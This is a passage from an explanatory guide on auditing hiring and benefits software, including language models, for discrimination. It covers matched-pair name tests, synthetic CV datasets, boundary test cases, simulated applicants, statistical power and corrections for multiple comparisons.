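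The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse which group a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used phrases about "cultural fit". Keita and colleagues cite research in which a more realistic hiring context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt told the model to avoid bias. An employer therefore can't rely on published results for the model in its software. The auditor has to test that model with the employer's own prompt, advertisements and form of output.

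### Choosing names and other signals

A name is useful only if the reader associates it with the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for distinctive names in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though they were much more common among Black babies. Kline and colleagues used a first name only if more than 90 per cent of the people with it belonged to one race. They combined first names and surnames to make about 500 full names for each race and sex, so that the result would not depend on any single name.

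Auditors of language models can check whether a model recognises an applicant's intended race or sex by prompting it to state them. Gaebler and colleagues did this with fictitious teachers, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. When Keita and colleagues ran a similar check with four models, the models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost perfectly, the Native American ones 48 per cent of the time and the white ones 8 per cent of the time. The usual answer for white versions was "cannot tell", so a comparison with one of them is between an applicant whose race is signalled and one whose race is not.

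Names also suggest social class. Among babies with the white female names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 92 per cent had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 61 per cent for the Black female names. If employers had been reacting to class, Black names that suggest a more educated family should have done better than the others, but they did not. Aisha had the highest figure for mothers' education among the Black female names (77 per cent) and the lowest callback rate (2.2 per cent), while Latonya had the lowest education figure (31 per cent) and a callback rate of 9.1 per cent.

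This is weak evidence, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. Kline and colleagues, with far more applications, also found no significant differences between names of the same race and sex. Neither result rules out the possibility that employers assume all Black applicants are from a lower class and react to that. But an employer who assumes this is still judging people by race, and an auditor can show different treatment without separating reactions to race from reactions to class. To learn more about the cause, the auditor could choose Black and white names for which the mothers' education levels are similar.

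Chinese, Indian or Arab names can also suggest that the applicant is foreign, which raises questions about language and the right to work. Giving both versions the same local schooling and work permit answers some of these. An English first name might be expected to help as well, but a Canadian experiment by Philip Oreopoulos found no sign of it. Applicants with Chinese names got 5.3 points fewer callbacks than those with English names, and applicants with an English first name and a Chinese surname got 6.3 points fewer, according to a reanalysis by Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*

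Some systems never receive the applicant's name. The vendor may remove it, or the software may score only a questionnaire or a game. Changing the name will then make no difference to the result, even if the software discriminates based on other parts of the application. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts that Amazon's abandoned résumé tool penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. A test that changed only the first name would not have detected either penalty.

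Removing names may not change outcomes much. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios hardly changed, and language models could still infer race and sex from what remained. The auditor should therefore first find out which fields the software reads, then put the signal in one of them.

Clubs, colleges and addresses can all be signals, but they carry other information too. An address suggests income and the length of the commute. A club suggests that the applicant is sociable. Kline and colleagues dealt with this by giving some applicants an LGBTQ club and others an academic or political club, so that they could separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of belonging to any club. (Whether anyone can vary race alone is a harder question, which bears on what a result means.)

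### The Heckman and Siegelman objection

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even perfectly matched applications can give the wrong answer. A résumé leaves a lot out, so employers have to guess the rest. Suppose they invite an applicant if their score for the résumé plus their guess about everything else is more than 70 points. The guesses average zero for both white and Black applicants, but their standard deviation is 10 for white applicants and 8 for Black applicants. The last column adds discrimination, as a two-point penalty for being Black.

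| Merits of the résumé | White applicants invited | Black applicants invited, no penalty | Black applicants invited, two-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 80 | 84% | 89% | 84% |

Unusually favourable and unusually unfavourable guesses are both more common in the group with the wider spread, here the white applicants. An applicant with a weak résumé needs an unusually favourable guess to succeed, while one with a strong résumé fails only after an unusually unfavourable guess. Without any penalty, the employers therefore seem to favour white applicants at 60 points and Black applicants at 80. With the penalty, the rates at 80 points are equal, so an experiment that used only strong résumés would find no discrimination.

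*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) proposed a correction that uses résumés of varying quality. In the example, improving the résumé from 60 to 80 points moves white applicants from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it, so their standard deviation is 10 points. The same improvement moves Black applicants, who face the penalty, from 1.5 standard deviations below to 1 above, so their standard deviation is 20/2.5, or 8 points. White applicants have an even chance of an invitation at 70 points and Black applicants at 72, and this two-point difference is the penalty.

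The researcher fits a statistical model to all the applications, assuming that the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution and that a better qualification raises an employer's opinion of Black and white applicants equally. The second assumption may be false. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés helped Black applicants much less than white applicants. A researcher using the correction would attribute this to a difference in the spread of unseen qualities, but employers who gave Black applicants less credit for the same skills would produce the same pattern. If the résumés vary in several qualifications, the researcher can partly check the assumption by comparing each qualification's effect for Black applicants with its effect for white applicants, because the ratio should be the same for every qualification.

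Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten experiments that had suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. These changes are a good reason to doubt the exact size of the gaps in older experiments, though an estimate can lose significance because the corrected figure is less precise.

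The objection matters less to an auditor testing for disparate treatment. Heckman and Siegelman wanted to isolate a penalty for race, but the law forbids employers to treat equal applications differently because of race, even if they do so because of what they believe about how much the groups vary. In the example, employers who invite 16 per cent of white applicants and 11 per cent of Black applicants with the same résumé are treating them differently. The objection does make a pass weaker evidence of equal treatment, because invitation rates can be equal at one level of applicant quality and unequal at another. Auditors should therefore use weak, middling and strong profiles and report the results for each level separately.

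Software often makes this easier because it produces a score before anyone applies a cut-off. The problem comes from turning a judgement into a yes or a no, so an auditor who can see the scores should compare them as well as the decisions. Varying the applicants' quality also exposes software that cannot assess applicants at all. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

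### Contact details and other practical care

The contact details on a fictitious application should not belong to anyone outside the audit. If an invented phone number belongs to a stranger, the stranger gets the employer's calls and the auditor wrongly records a rejection. Bertrand and Mullainathan made up addresses on real streets and used phone lines that led only to voicemail. Kline and colleagues made sure that no two applicants to the same firm shared a phone number or e-mail address, so that they could match each reply to an applicant and the firm would not notice that the applications were linked.

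A test on a supplied copy of the software doesn't need working contact details. The auditor can use North American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, which the telephone industry reserves for fiction, and email addresses at example.com, a domain that nobody can register. A live test needs real numbers and mailboxes that the auditor controls. In both cases, the auditor should check online that no real person has the same combination of name, school and employer, since software that looks up applicants might otherwise find that person.

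Real résumés need more work before they can serve as base profiles. Bertrand and Mullainathan used only résumés more than six months old, and moved each one to the other city by replacing its schools and employers with local ones. Gaebler and colleagues removed addresses and phone numbers by hand. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband or motherhood, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities.

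In a live test, applications that arrive together and look alike may trigger a check for duplicates. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs and varied the layout of the résumés. Live tests also take up recruiters' time and can take interview places from real applicants, so the auditor should decline interviews quickly. When the test is over, the employer needs a list of the fictitious applications so it can delete them. Otherwise they will distort the next comparison of selection rates and may end up in the data the vendor uses to retrain the software.

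## Generating synthetic datasets and simulated scenarios

Matched pairs show how software reacts to one characteristic, but an auditor needs a varied set of applicants to estimate selection rates or see how a system handles unusual cases. Auditors sometimes have to invent all of these applicants, because a new system has no records, privacy law may block access to real ones, and some groups appear too rarely in the logs to test. OECD's *NYC Bias Audit With Synthetic Data* describes a service from the vendor FairNow that generates résumés for employers whose tool has not launched or whose data are unavailable. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports that the company had too few real candidates of known race, so it used a language model to simulate candidates.

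Auditors can sometimes test a system on real people's data even before it is deployed. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) used the firm's historic data because the firm had not yet deployed its tool. Old applications preserve the links between sex, race, education and work history, which auditors have to guess when they invent applicants.

If an auditor guesses wrong about how common a trait is in each group, synthetic data can completely hide a disparity. The program described earlier, which rejects anyone with a long employment gap, gave women an impact ratio of 0.67 because 40 of 100 women but only 10 of 100 men had such a gap. Suppose an auditor knows only that a quarter of all applicants have one, and so assigns a gap to 25 of 100 invented men and 25 of 100 invented women. The program then advances 75 of each, and the ratio is 1. Invented applicants can show how software treats a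 given kind of application, but not how many people in each group submit that kind.

### Templates, statistics and language models

The oldest method is the hand-written template. The auditor writes a skeleton application with blanks and lists the values allowed in each. A program fills in every combination, and the auditor deletes the impossible ones. Ten job histories, five degrees and four lengths of service make 200 CVs. The auditor knows exactly how any two of them differ, which makes faults easy to trace. But the CVs are tidier than real ones and reflect the auditor's idea of a normal career. They also share parts, so if the software misreads one job history, it misreads all 20 CVs that contain it. A significance test that treats all 200 as independent therefore overstates the evidence.

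Another method is to generate records from the statistics of real ones. The auditor measures how common each age, degree and occupation is and how often they occur together, then generates fictional people with the same pattern. Drawing each field separately produces 23-year-olds with 20 years' experience, but measuring every combination takes far more data than most auditors have. Seven racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and 20 occupations make 1,120 combinations, so 5,000 records would leave fewer than five people in each on average. The method also reproduces past discrimination. If employers rarely promoted women, few of the fictional women will have been managers. That is useful for estimating disparate impact, because real applicants' records reflect the same discrimination, but it would spoil a comparison of equally qualified men and women.

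A language model can write fluent, varied applications in minutes. The auditor specifies the job and the level of experience, has the model write a base profile, then has it add a signal of sex, age or disability. When adding the signal, the model may also change the qualifications, for example by giving the woman's version more modest achievements. To prevent this, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, first generate résumés with no identity signal, then add one in a separate step with an instruction to leave the qualifications alone. Models do not always follow instructions, so the auditor should also compare the versions line by line, which a simple program can do.

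A model may also give higher scores to text in its own style. If the same family of models writes the résumés and scores them, this effect gets mixed into the results, so Yashwant and colleagues recommend using different families. An auditor cannot choose the model inside an employer's system, and so has to change the one that writes the résumés.

### A dataset of 1,730 synthetic CVs

The most carefully documented invented population in hiring comes from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, combined sampling with a good deal of work by hand:

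1. Between June 2023 and May 2024, volunteers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland donated 1,211 CVs and answered questions about their age, gender, religion, origin and disability. The team could use 948 of the CVs.
2. The team removed names, addresses and photographs, translated the CVs into English by machine, converted them into structured records and corrected the errors.
3. To protect donors, it split the contents into three unlinked tables, so that nobody could read a whole career beside the donor's religion.
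4. For each new CV, the generator took a job sector, a length of experience and one demographic trait. It went ahead only if at least 20 or so real CVs matched.
5. It drew the number of entries for each section from the pattern in the matching CVs. It then combined degrees and jobs in a sensible order, swapped in universities and employers from similar donors, and added skills that usually go with those degrees and jobs.
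6. A research assistant rated all 2,218 results for coherence, and the team kept the 1,730 that scored at least 4 out of 5.

The team compared the distribution of each characteristic in the synthetic and real CVs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The scores ranged from 0.01 for gender to 0.25 for LGBTQ+ status. The team also showed 300 crowd workers five real and five synthetic CVs each, all in the same plain format. The workers identified 53 per cent correctly, little better than guessing.

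Both checks are worth doing, but neither is enough for an audit. The first examines one characteristic at a time, so the invented applicants with employment gaps would pass it perfectly. Half are women and a quarter have a gap, as in the real pool, but using them changes the ratio from 0.67 to 1. The second shows that the CVs look real to people, but screening software may react to details that people ignore. A more direct check would be to run the same screening tool on the donated and synthetic CVs and see whether the differences between groups match. Saldivar and colleagues do not report such a check, and nobody can do it later because their ethics protocol requires them to destroy the donated CVs after publication.

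The dataset is weakest for the groups that auditors most need synthetic applicants to represent. Eighty-four donors had a disability, but the rule that protects donors blocked every combination that included a disability, so the final set has no disabled applicants. It also has no Muslims, Jews, Hindus or Buddhists. Of the 242 CVs generated by LGBTQ+ status, only about 15 (6 per cent) represent LGBTQ+ people. No CV combines two traits, such as being a woman and being over 50. The coherence check also removed unusual careers, including some that the team accepted were possible, and these may be the careers that screening software handles worst. The dataset is a reasonable benchmark for comparing ranking methods on office jobs, but auditors cannot use it to test how a tool would treat disabled applicants.

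### Synthetic data in the EU AI Act

European law gives companies a reason to try synthetic data first. Amendments to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Sensitive data include race, religion and health, but not sex or age. The processing must be strictly necessary. One condition is that synthetic or anonymised data would not achieve the purpose, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm DLA Piper describes the test as whether other data could achieve that purpose "effectively".

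Saldivar and colleagues, citing Article 10(5), wrote that the Act recommends synthetic data as the primary option. According to the legislative alert service BILL, the amendments deleted that provision. The new wording is better read as a condition on using sensitive data than as an endorsement of synthetic data. A provider can use fictitious applicants to test whether its software reacts to an Arab name, so it would struggle to justify collecting real people's ethnicity for that purpose. It would have a much stronger case for collecting ethnicity to measure how many real Arab applicants its software rejects, because fictitious applicants can't provide that number.

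### Random scores and perfect scores

New York City lets auditors use test data when there are too few historical records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the published reports relied on test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from `random.uniform`, a function in the Python programming language that returns a random number from a chosen range, with every value equally likely.

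An audit that replaces a tool's scores with random numbers doesn't test the tool. Suppose a tool gives every man a score of 90 and every woman a score of 10. If an auditor replaces those scores with random numbers, about half the men and half the women will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1. A perfectly fair tool would get the same result. If the groups are small, chance may push the ratio below 0.8, but that failing result wouldn't be evidence about the tool either. Random scores are only useful for checking that the auditor's code calculates ratios correctly.

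Gerchick and colleagues also criticise BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), an audit in which every group had the same selection rate. The audited software photographs candidates by webcam during a programming test and flags possible cheating. It raises its main flag when 90 per cent of a candidate's pictures contain no face. HackerRank, the vendor, had no self-declared race or sex data for its users, so it tested the software on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs. A photograph counted as "selected" if the software did not flag it. The selection rate was 1.000 for both sexes, all four racial groups and every combination of the two, so every impact ratio was also 1.000.

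These numbers show that the software can find a face in a photograph chosen because it shows one. Some face detectors have failed to do this for darker-skinned people, so the result is useful. But it gives almost no information about how the software performs on candidates, who sit in dim rooms with cheap cameras, look away from the screen and share homes with people who walk past. A test that every case passes cannot distinguish a fair system from one whose faults appear only in harder conditions. The auditor should have added dark, blurred and partly hidden faces until the software began to make mistakes, then compared the results across groups.

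BABL AI warned that the data were limited in amount and quality and that readers should interpret the conclusions accordingly, but it still gave the system an overall "PASS". The report also describes a sample of 100 images per category, while its results list at least 2,000 for each combination of sex and race, with no explanation of the difference.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

An auditor who invents test cases usually varies the characteristics that the law names. Software may react to something else that is closely tied to them, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. They tested seven language models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications for each task. The search works like this:

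1. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar ones and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It does not see any decisions.
3. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the attribute and one that removes it. Another model discards attributes whose versions also differ in other ways.
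4. The tested model decides on both versions, and the program counts the discordant pairs and applies McNemar's test.
5. The program drops attributes that look hopeless, tests the rest on more applications, and stops early when the evidence is very strong.

To limit false alarms, the program divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of attributes tested. With 50 attributes, a result would need a p-value below 0.001.

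The search found biases that earlier researchers had looked for by hand. All the gender biases it reported favoured women, and all the racial biases favoured minority groups. It also found biases that nobody had listed. QwQ-32B advanced job applicants 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed Spanish skills, although the advertisement did not ask for languages. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants with better English, by up to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested, so the method is of more lasting interest than the results.

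A factor found this way is only a lead. Good English may be a fair requirement for some jobs, but it seems irrelevant to a loan, and a lender that rewards it may disadvantage immigrants. About a third of the reported biases had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should repeat the test on fresh applications before reporting a bias. The step that discards badly made versions removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes but still let some odd applications through, such as one from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia. The search also misses any attribute that the proposing model does not suggest. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 hidden biases in one model, the search found 34.

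Auditors would need to remove one filter from the design. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that don't appear in a model's written reasoning, so they excluded any attribute that often appeared there as a reason. In the loan task, they reported a religion bias only for Claude Sonnet 4 and excluded religion for the other six models because it appeared as a reason in their responses. The filter suits research into whether a model's reasoning is honest, but a discrimination audit also has to catch stated biases, because a lender that openly counts religion breaks the rule just as much as one that hides it.

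### Proposals for applicant-tracking software

Two proposals from 2026 apply similar tests to applicant-tracking software, which employers use to store, rank and filter applications. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, want a test cheap enough to repeat whenever a vendor retrains a model. They generated 100 base candidates for five jobs and made ten versions of each, one neutral and nine with a signal of a trait such as age, disability or place of residence. Some candidates were unsuited to the job, so the test could also detect software that favors an unqualified candidate because of a signal.

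They calculated nine measures for each of the ten versions. Changes in score and the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist were within the limits they had set. Two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put suitable people first, gave borderline results. Movement in the ranking can matter even when the shortlist is unchanged, since a candidate who drops from second to ninth in a top ten may never get a call. However, one of the borderline results was for the neutral version, which carries no signal to discriminate against, and an auditor should expect a few borderline results among 90.

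*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) starts from existing applications and tests each decision separately. The auditor lists the fields that reveal a protected characteristic, resets them to the values of the most favoured group and scores the application again. If the cut-off for an interview is 70, an applicant whose score rises from 68 to 73 lost an interview because of those fields. An applicant whose score rises from 40 to 50 lost more points, but would be rejected either way. The method flags the first applicant's case for review, whereas an impact ratio cannot identify individual cases.

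Barach tested the method on census incomes and on the COMPAS records, neither of which contains hiring decisions. Reviewing 5 per cent of the decisions found 55 per cent of the people harmed, compared with 6 per cent when reviewers picked people by group. These figures are limited evidence that the method works, because the paper defines harm by the same re-scoring. Someone who loses out through a field that the auditor did not list counts as unharmed. Barach acknowledges that the method misses such proxies, and found that correcting the flagged decisions did not close the gap between groups. An auditor could first use an automated search like that of Arcuschin and colleagues to build a better list of fields.

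### Testing a rule at its limits

When the standard is a plain rule, a few well-chosen cases with known answers are a better test than a realistic population. Suppose a benefits program should accept a household if its income last month was no more than $2,000 for one person, plus $700 for each additional person. The software must ignore religion, and it must refer the claim to a caseworker if information is missing or contradictory in a way that could change the answer.

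| Case | People | Income last month | Other facts | Expected answer | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,999 | – | Accept | Limit too low |
| 2 | 1 | $2,000 | – | Accept | "Less than" in place of "no more than" |
| 3 | 1 | $2,001 | – | Reject | Limit too high, or income rounded |
| 4 | 3 | $3,400 | – | Accept | Allowance for extra people too low |
| 5 | 3 | $3,401 | – | Reject | Allowance for extra people too high |
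| 6 | 1 | $1,900 | Averaged $2,300 over the past year | Accept | Use of annual income |
| 7 | 1 | $2,000 | A note mentions the applicant's mosque | Accept | Penalty for religion |
| 8 | 1 | $2,001 | A note mentions the applicant's mosque | Reject | Preference for religion |
| 9 | 1 | Blank | – | Refer | Blank treated as zero |
| 10 | 2 stated, 3 named | $3,000 | – | Refer | Software picks one household size |
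| 11 | 2 stated, 3 named | $2,500 | – | Accept | Needless referral |

The first five cases sit at the limits because programmers often make mistakes there. Random cases would probably miss these mistakes. If the software is wrong only at exactly $2,000, and an auditor draws 1,000 incomes at random from every whole dollar between $0 and $4,000, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of them is $2,000. Case 2 reveals the fault but not how many people it has affected, so the auditor should then search the logs for single claimants with that income.

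Free text often contains forbidden information, even when the form has no box for it. In one of the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision while all the financial details stayed the same. The model's bias favoured minority religions. Case 7 would miss such a bias because the software should accept the applicant anyway, so the auditor also needs case 8. If the software gives inconsistent answers, the auditor should repeat both cases with and without the note.

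A contradictory record doesn't by itself determine the correct answer, so the auditor has to find out what the rules require. In case 10, the income limit is $2,700 for two people and $3,400 for three, so a household with an income of $3,000 qualifies only if the part of the form that lists three people is right. In case 11, the household qualifies either way. Software that uses the first number it finds, without flagging the contradiction, would get case 10 wrong even though it got case 11 right.

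The expected answers for the test cases should come from the law or the policy, before anyone runs the software. If the vendor supplies them, the test may only confirm that the software matches the vendor's misreading of the rules. It is safer for two people who know the rules to work through the cases separately. Where they disagree, the rule may be unclear, and the agency needs to settle what it means before the auditor can call either answer a fault.

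### Simulated users

An auditor cannot use a single form to test a system that reaches a decision through a conversation or over several steps. The auditor can instead write a script for a simulated user that sets out the facts of the case, what to reveal at each stage and what should happen at the end. For example, a claimant first gives an income of $2,100. When the system asks for a payslip, the claimant explains that this was the figure for the month before last and that last month's was $1,900. The system should accept the claim and record the correction. A faulty system might keep the first figure or treat the change as a sign of fraud.

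A fixed script gives the same test every time but has no answer when the system asks an unexpected question. A language model playing the claimant can answer any question, but it may invent a second job or get the number of children wrong. The auditor should therefore check each transcript against the claimant's assigned facts and exclude those with errors. The person checking should not see the system's decisions, because they could bias which transcripts are excluded.

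Eightfold used simulated candidates in the 2026 audit of its AI Interviewer, which asks candidates questions and helps assess their answers. A language model played 12 personas, with names chosen to signal race and sex. Eightfold ran the tests, and BABL AI audited them. Each of seven racial groups had 238 interviews, and the impact ratios were between 0.963 and 1. If each group's interviews were split evenly among the personas, each persona accounted for about 20 of them, so the sample is much less varied than 238 real people would be.

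The interviews were a reasonable way to test whether names strongly affect the software's scores, and Eightfold clearly labels the results as synthetic. But the names were the only planned difference between the groups. If the software gives lower scores to people who pause, use unfamiliar idioms or give short answers, and such people are more common in some groups, this audit would not have detected it. A closer test would copy those habits from transcripts of real interviews and give them to the simulated candidates, while keeping the substance of their answers the same.

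## Checking that the test could have found a fault

Impact ratios close to 1, like those in Eightfold's audit, can come from a fair system or from a weak test of an unfair one. The auditor may have tested too few applicants, changed a detail that the software never reads, or analysed the results in a way that could not reveal a gap. Anyone who reports "no difference found" should therefore also report the smallest difference the test would have detected.

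### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Auditors usually aim for 80 per cent, which means missing one in five real faults of that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference that the test would find with that probability.

To work out how many applicants a test needs, the auditor first chooses two selection rates that it should be able to tell apart. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For two groups of equal size, a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, it becomes

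n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of applicants in each group. If the expected z were exactly 1.96, the test would find the gap only half the time, and the extra 0.84 raises this to 80 per cent. For rates of 50 and 40 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. The pooled z-test needs a few more, so 390 in each group is a sensible target.

| Applicants in each group | Chance of detecting 50% against 40% | Smallest gap below 50% that the test would usually find |
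|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 26 points |
| 100 | 30% | 19 points |
| 200 | 52% | 14 points |
| 390 | 80% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 6 points |

An auditor who relied on a significance test of 100 men and 100 women would miss a true impact ratio of 0.8 about seven times in ten.

A test needs more people when the groups are unequal in size. If men make up 90 per cent of the applicants, the same test needs about 2,100 people (1,890 men and 210 women), compared with about 770 when the groups are equal. Adding more men soon stops helping, because the uncertainty about the women's rate remains. With only 100 women, the minimum detectable effect would be 13 or 14 points even with an unlimited number of men.

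An auditor who invents the applicants can choose how many belong to each group. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to the standard deviation of each group's results. If the two groups' rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the best split is almost exactly half and half, but if they are 50 and 5 per cent, about 70 per cent of the applicants should come from the first group.

Detecting small gaps takes large samples, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, applied a similar formula to published results for face-recognition systems. Detecting a gap of 14.8 percentage points between women's and men's recognition rates required a sample of 154, while detecting a gap of 0.11 points required more than 536,000.

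Comparing error rates requires more people than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of them. A false negative rate, for example, leaves out everyone whose true outcome was negative. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, testing for a gap in true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in selection rates.

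In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated bias tests of software that predicts students' results. The tests compared two groups on the probability that a model ranks a student who succeeds above one who does not. With 1,000 students split evenly between the groups, power reached 80 per cent only if this probability differed by at least 0.1, for instance 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in the other. When 90 per cent of the students belonged to one group, power stayed low even with 2,000 students. Borchers notes that earlier studies in this field typically declared models fair without considering power.

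Testing with matched pairs takes a smaller sample than comparing two groups of unrelated people. In the fourteen-model test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by about two points. An auditor would need roughly 970 matched pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap. With unrelated applicants, the auditor would need about 2,900 in each group.

### Many comparisons

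If an auditor tests a fair system at the 5 per cent significance level, an average of one comparison in 20 will give a false alarm. With 36 comparisons, the auditor should expect 1.8 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 84 per cent if the comparisons are independent. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of their two recruiter roles, so without a correction they could have expected about 28 false alarms per role.

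The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, but greatly reduces the test's power. With 36 comparisons the threshold falls to 0.0014, and detecting a difference between rates of 50 and 40 per cent takes about 800 applicants per group, twice as many as without the correction.

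The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the share of false alarms among the flagged results, on average, to a chosen level such as 5 per cent:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one its own threshold: its rank, divided by the number of comparisons, times 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that result and every result above it in the list.

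Here are ten invented comparisons:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | All above 0.05 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The auditor still flags the second result, although it misses its own threshold, because the fourth result meets its threshold. The auditor would flag five results without a correction and only the first with a Bonferroni correction.

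The auditor also has to decide which comparisons to count when correcting for multiple testing. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They had planned to correct across every test, but then noticed that some tests reused the same data and removed the overlap. Four results remained significant, compared with six under the original plan and three under a stricter correction. They reported all three counts, as auditors should when they change a planned analysis.

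Checking the results repeatedly while the data come in raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding comparisons does. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level after each fifth of the data has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues avoids this with stopping rules from clinical trials. Before the correction for the number of attributes, a result after a quarter of the applications would need a p-value below about 0.0001, and one after half of them a p-value below about 0.006. The search also drops an attribute if its chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1 per cent. Together the rules saved about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

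Statistical corrections don't account for examples that someone picks out after seeing the results. Roy and colleagues found no significant effect of caste surnames, but they point to single cases such as a "Pooja Nadar" who scored 55 where a "Pooja Duraisamy" scored 78. Each résumé had 80 versions with different names, so someone searching through them would find striking pairs even if the scores varied at random. Such a pair is a reason to run a new test on those two surnames.

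When several analyses are reasonable, the auditor can run them all. Keita and colleagues recalculated the salary gap they had found in 48 ways, varying which answers they kept and how they treated extreme values, and the men's versions had the higher average every time.

### Showing that a gap is small

A result that isn't statistically significant shows only that the data do not rule out a gap of zero. The data may not rule out a large gap either, so the result does not show that the system is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the starting assumption as a choice about who bears the burden of proof. The auditor has to prove a fault if the starting assumption is that the system complies, while the company has to prove that there is no fault if the assumption is that it doesn't.

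Equivalence testing takes the second approach. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance, and the system passes only if the data show that the gap lies inside it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) bases the verdict on the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

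Take a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction:

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 49% | −10.6 to 12.6 points | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 50% | 49% | −1.6 to 3.6 points | Pass |
| 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 7.4 to 12.6 points | Fail |

An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in either of the first two cases. With 100,000 applicants in each group, it would flag the one-point gap, but the equivalence test would still pass it. The equivalence test needs a larger sample, however. A system that selects exactly half of each group needs about 1,700 applicants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

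A regulator may want one test to certify violations and another to screen for them. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), the priority in certifying is to avoid false accusations, while the priority in screening is to miss as few violations as possible.

### Tests that could not have worked

A test with a large sample can still miss a fault if it miscalculates the uncertainty. Huang and Hooker found this problem in the kind of proxy test that Colorado has drafted for insurers, which compares a variable's coefficient in two regressions, one with race and one without. The usual formula for the uncertainty in the difference treats the two regressions as independent. But both use the same quoted prices, so their errors largely cancel when the auditor subtracts one coefficient from the other, and the formula greatly overstates the uncertainty. On car insurance quotes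 from 34 Illinois companies, the test flagged no companies with the usual formula and 16 with the corrected one. The data described postcode areas and a single type of driver, so this is better evidence about the formula than about the companies.

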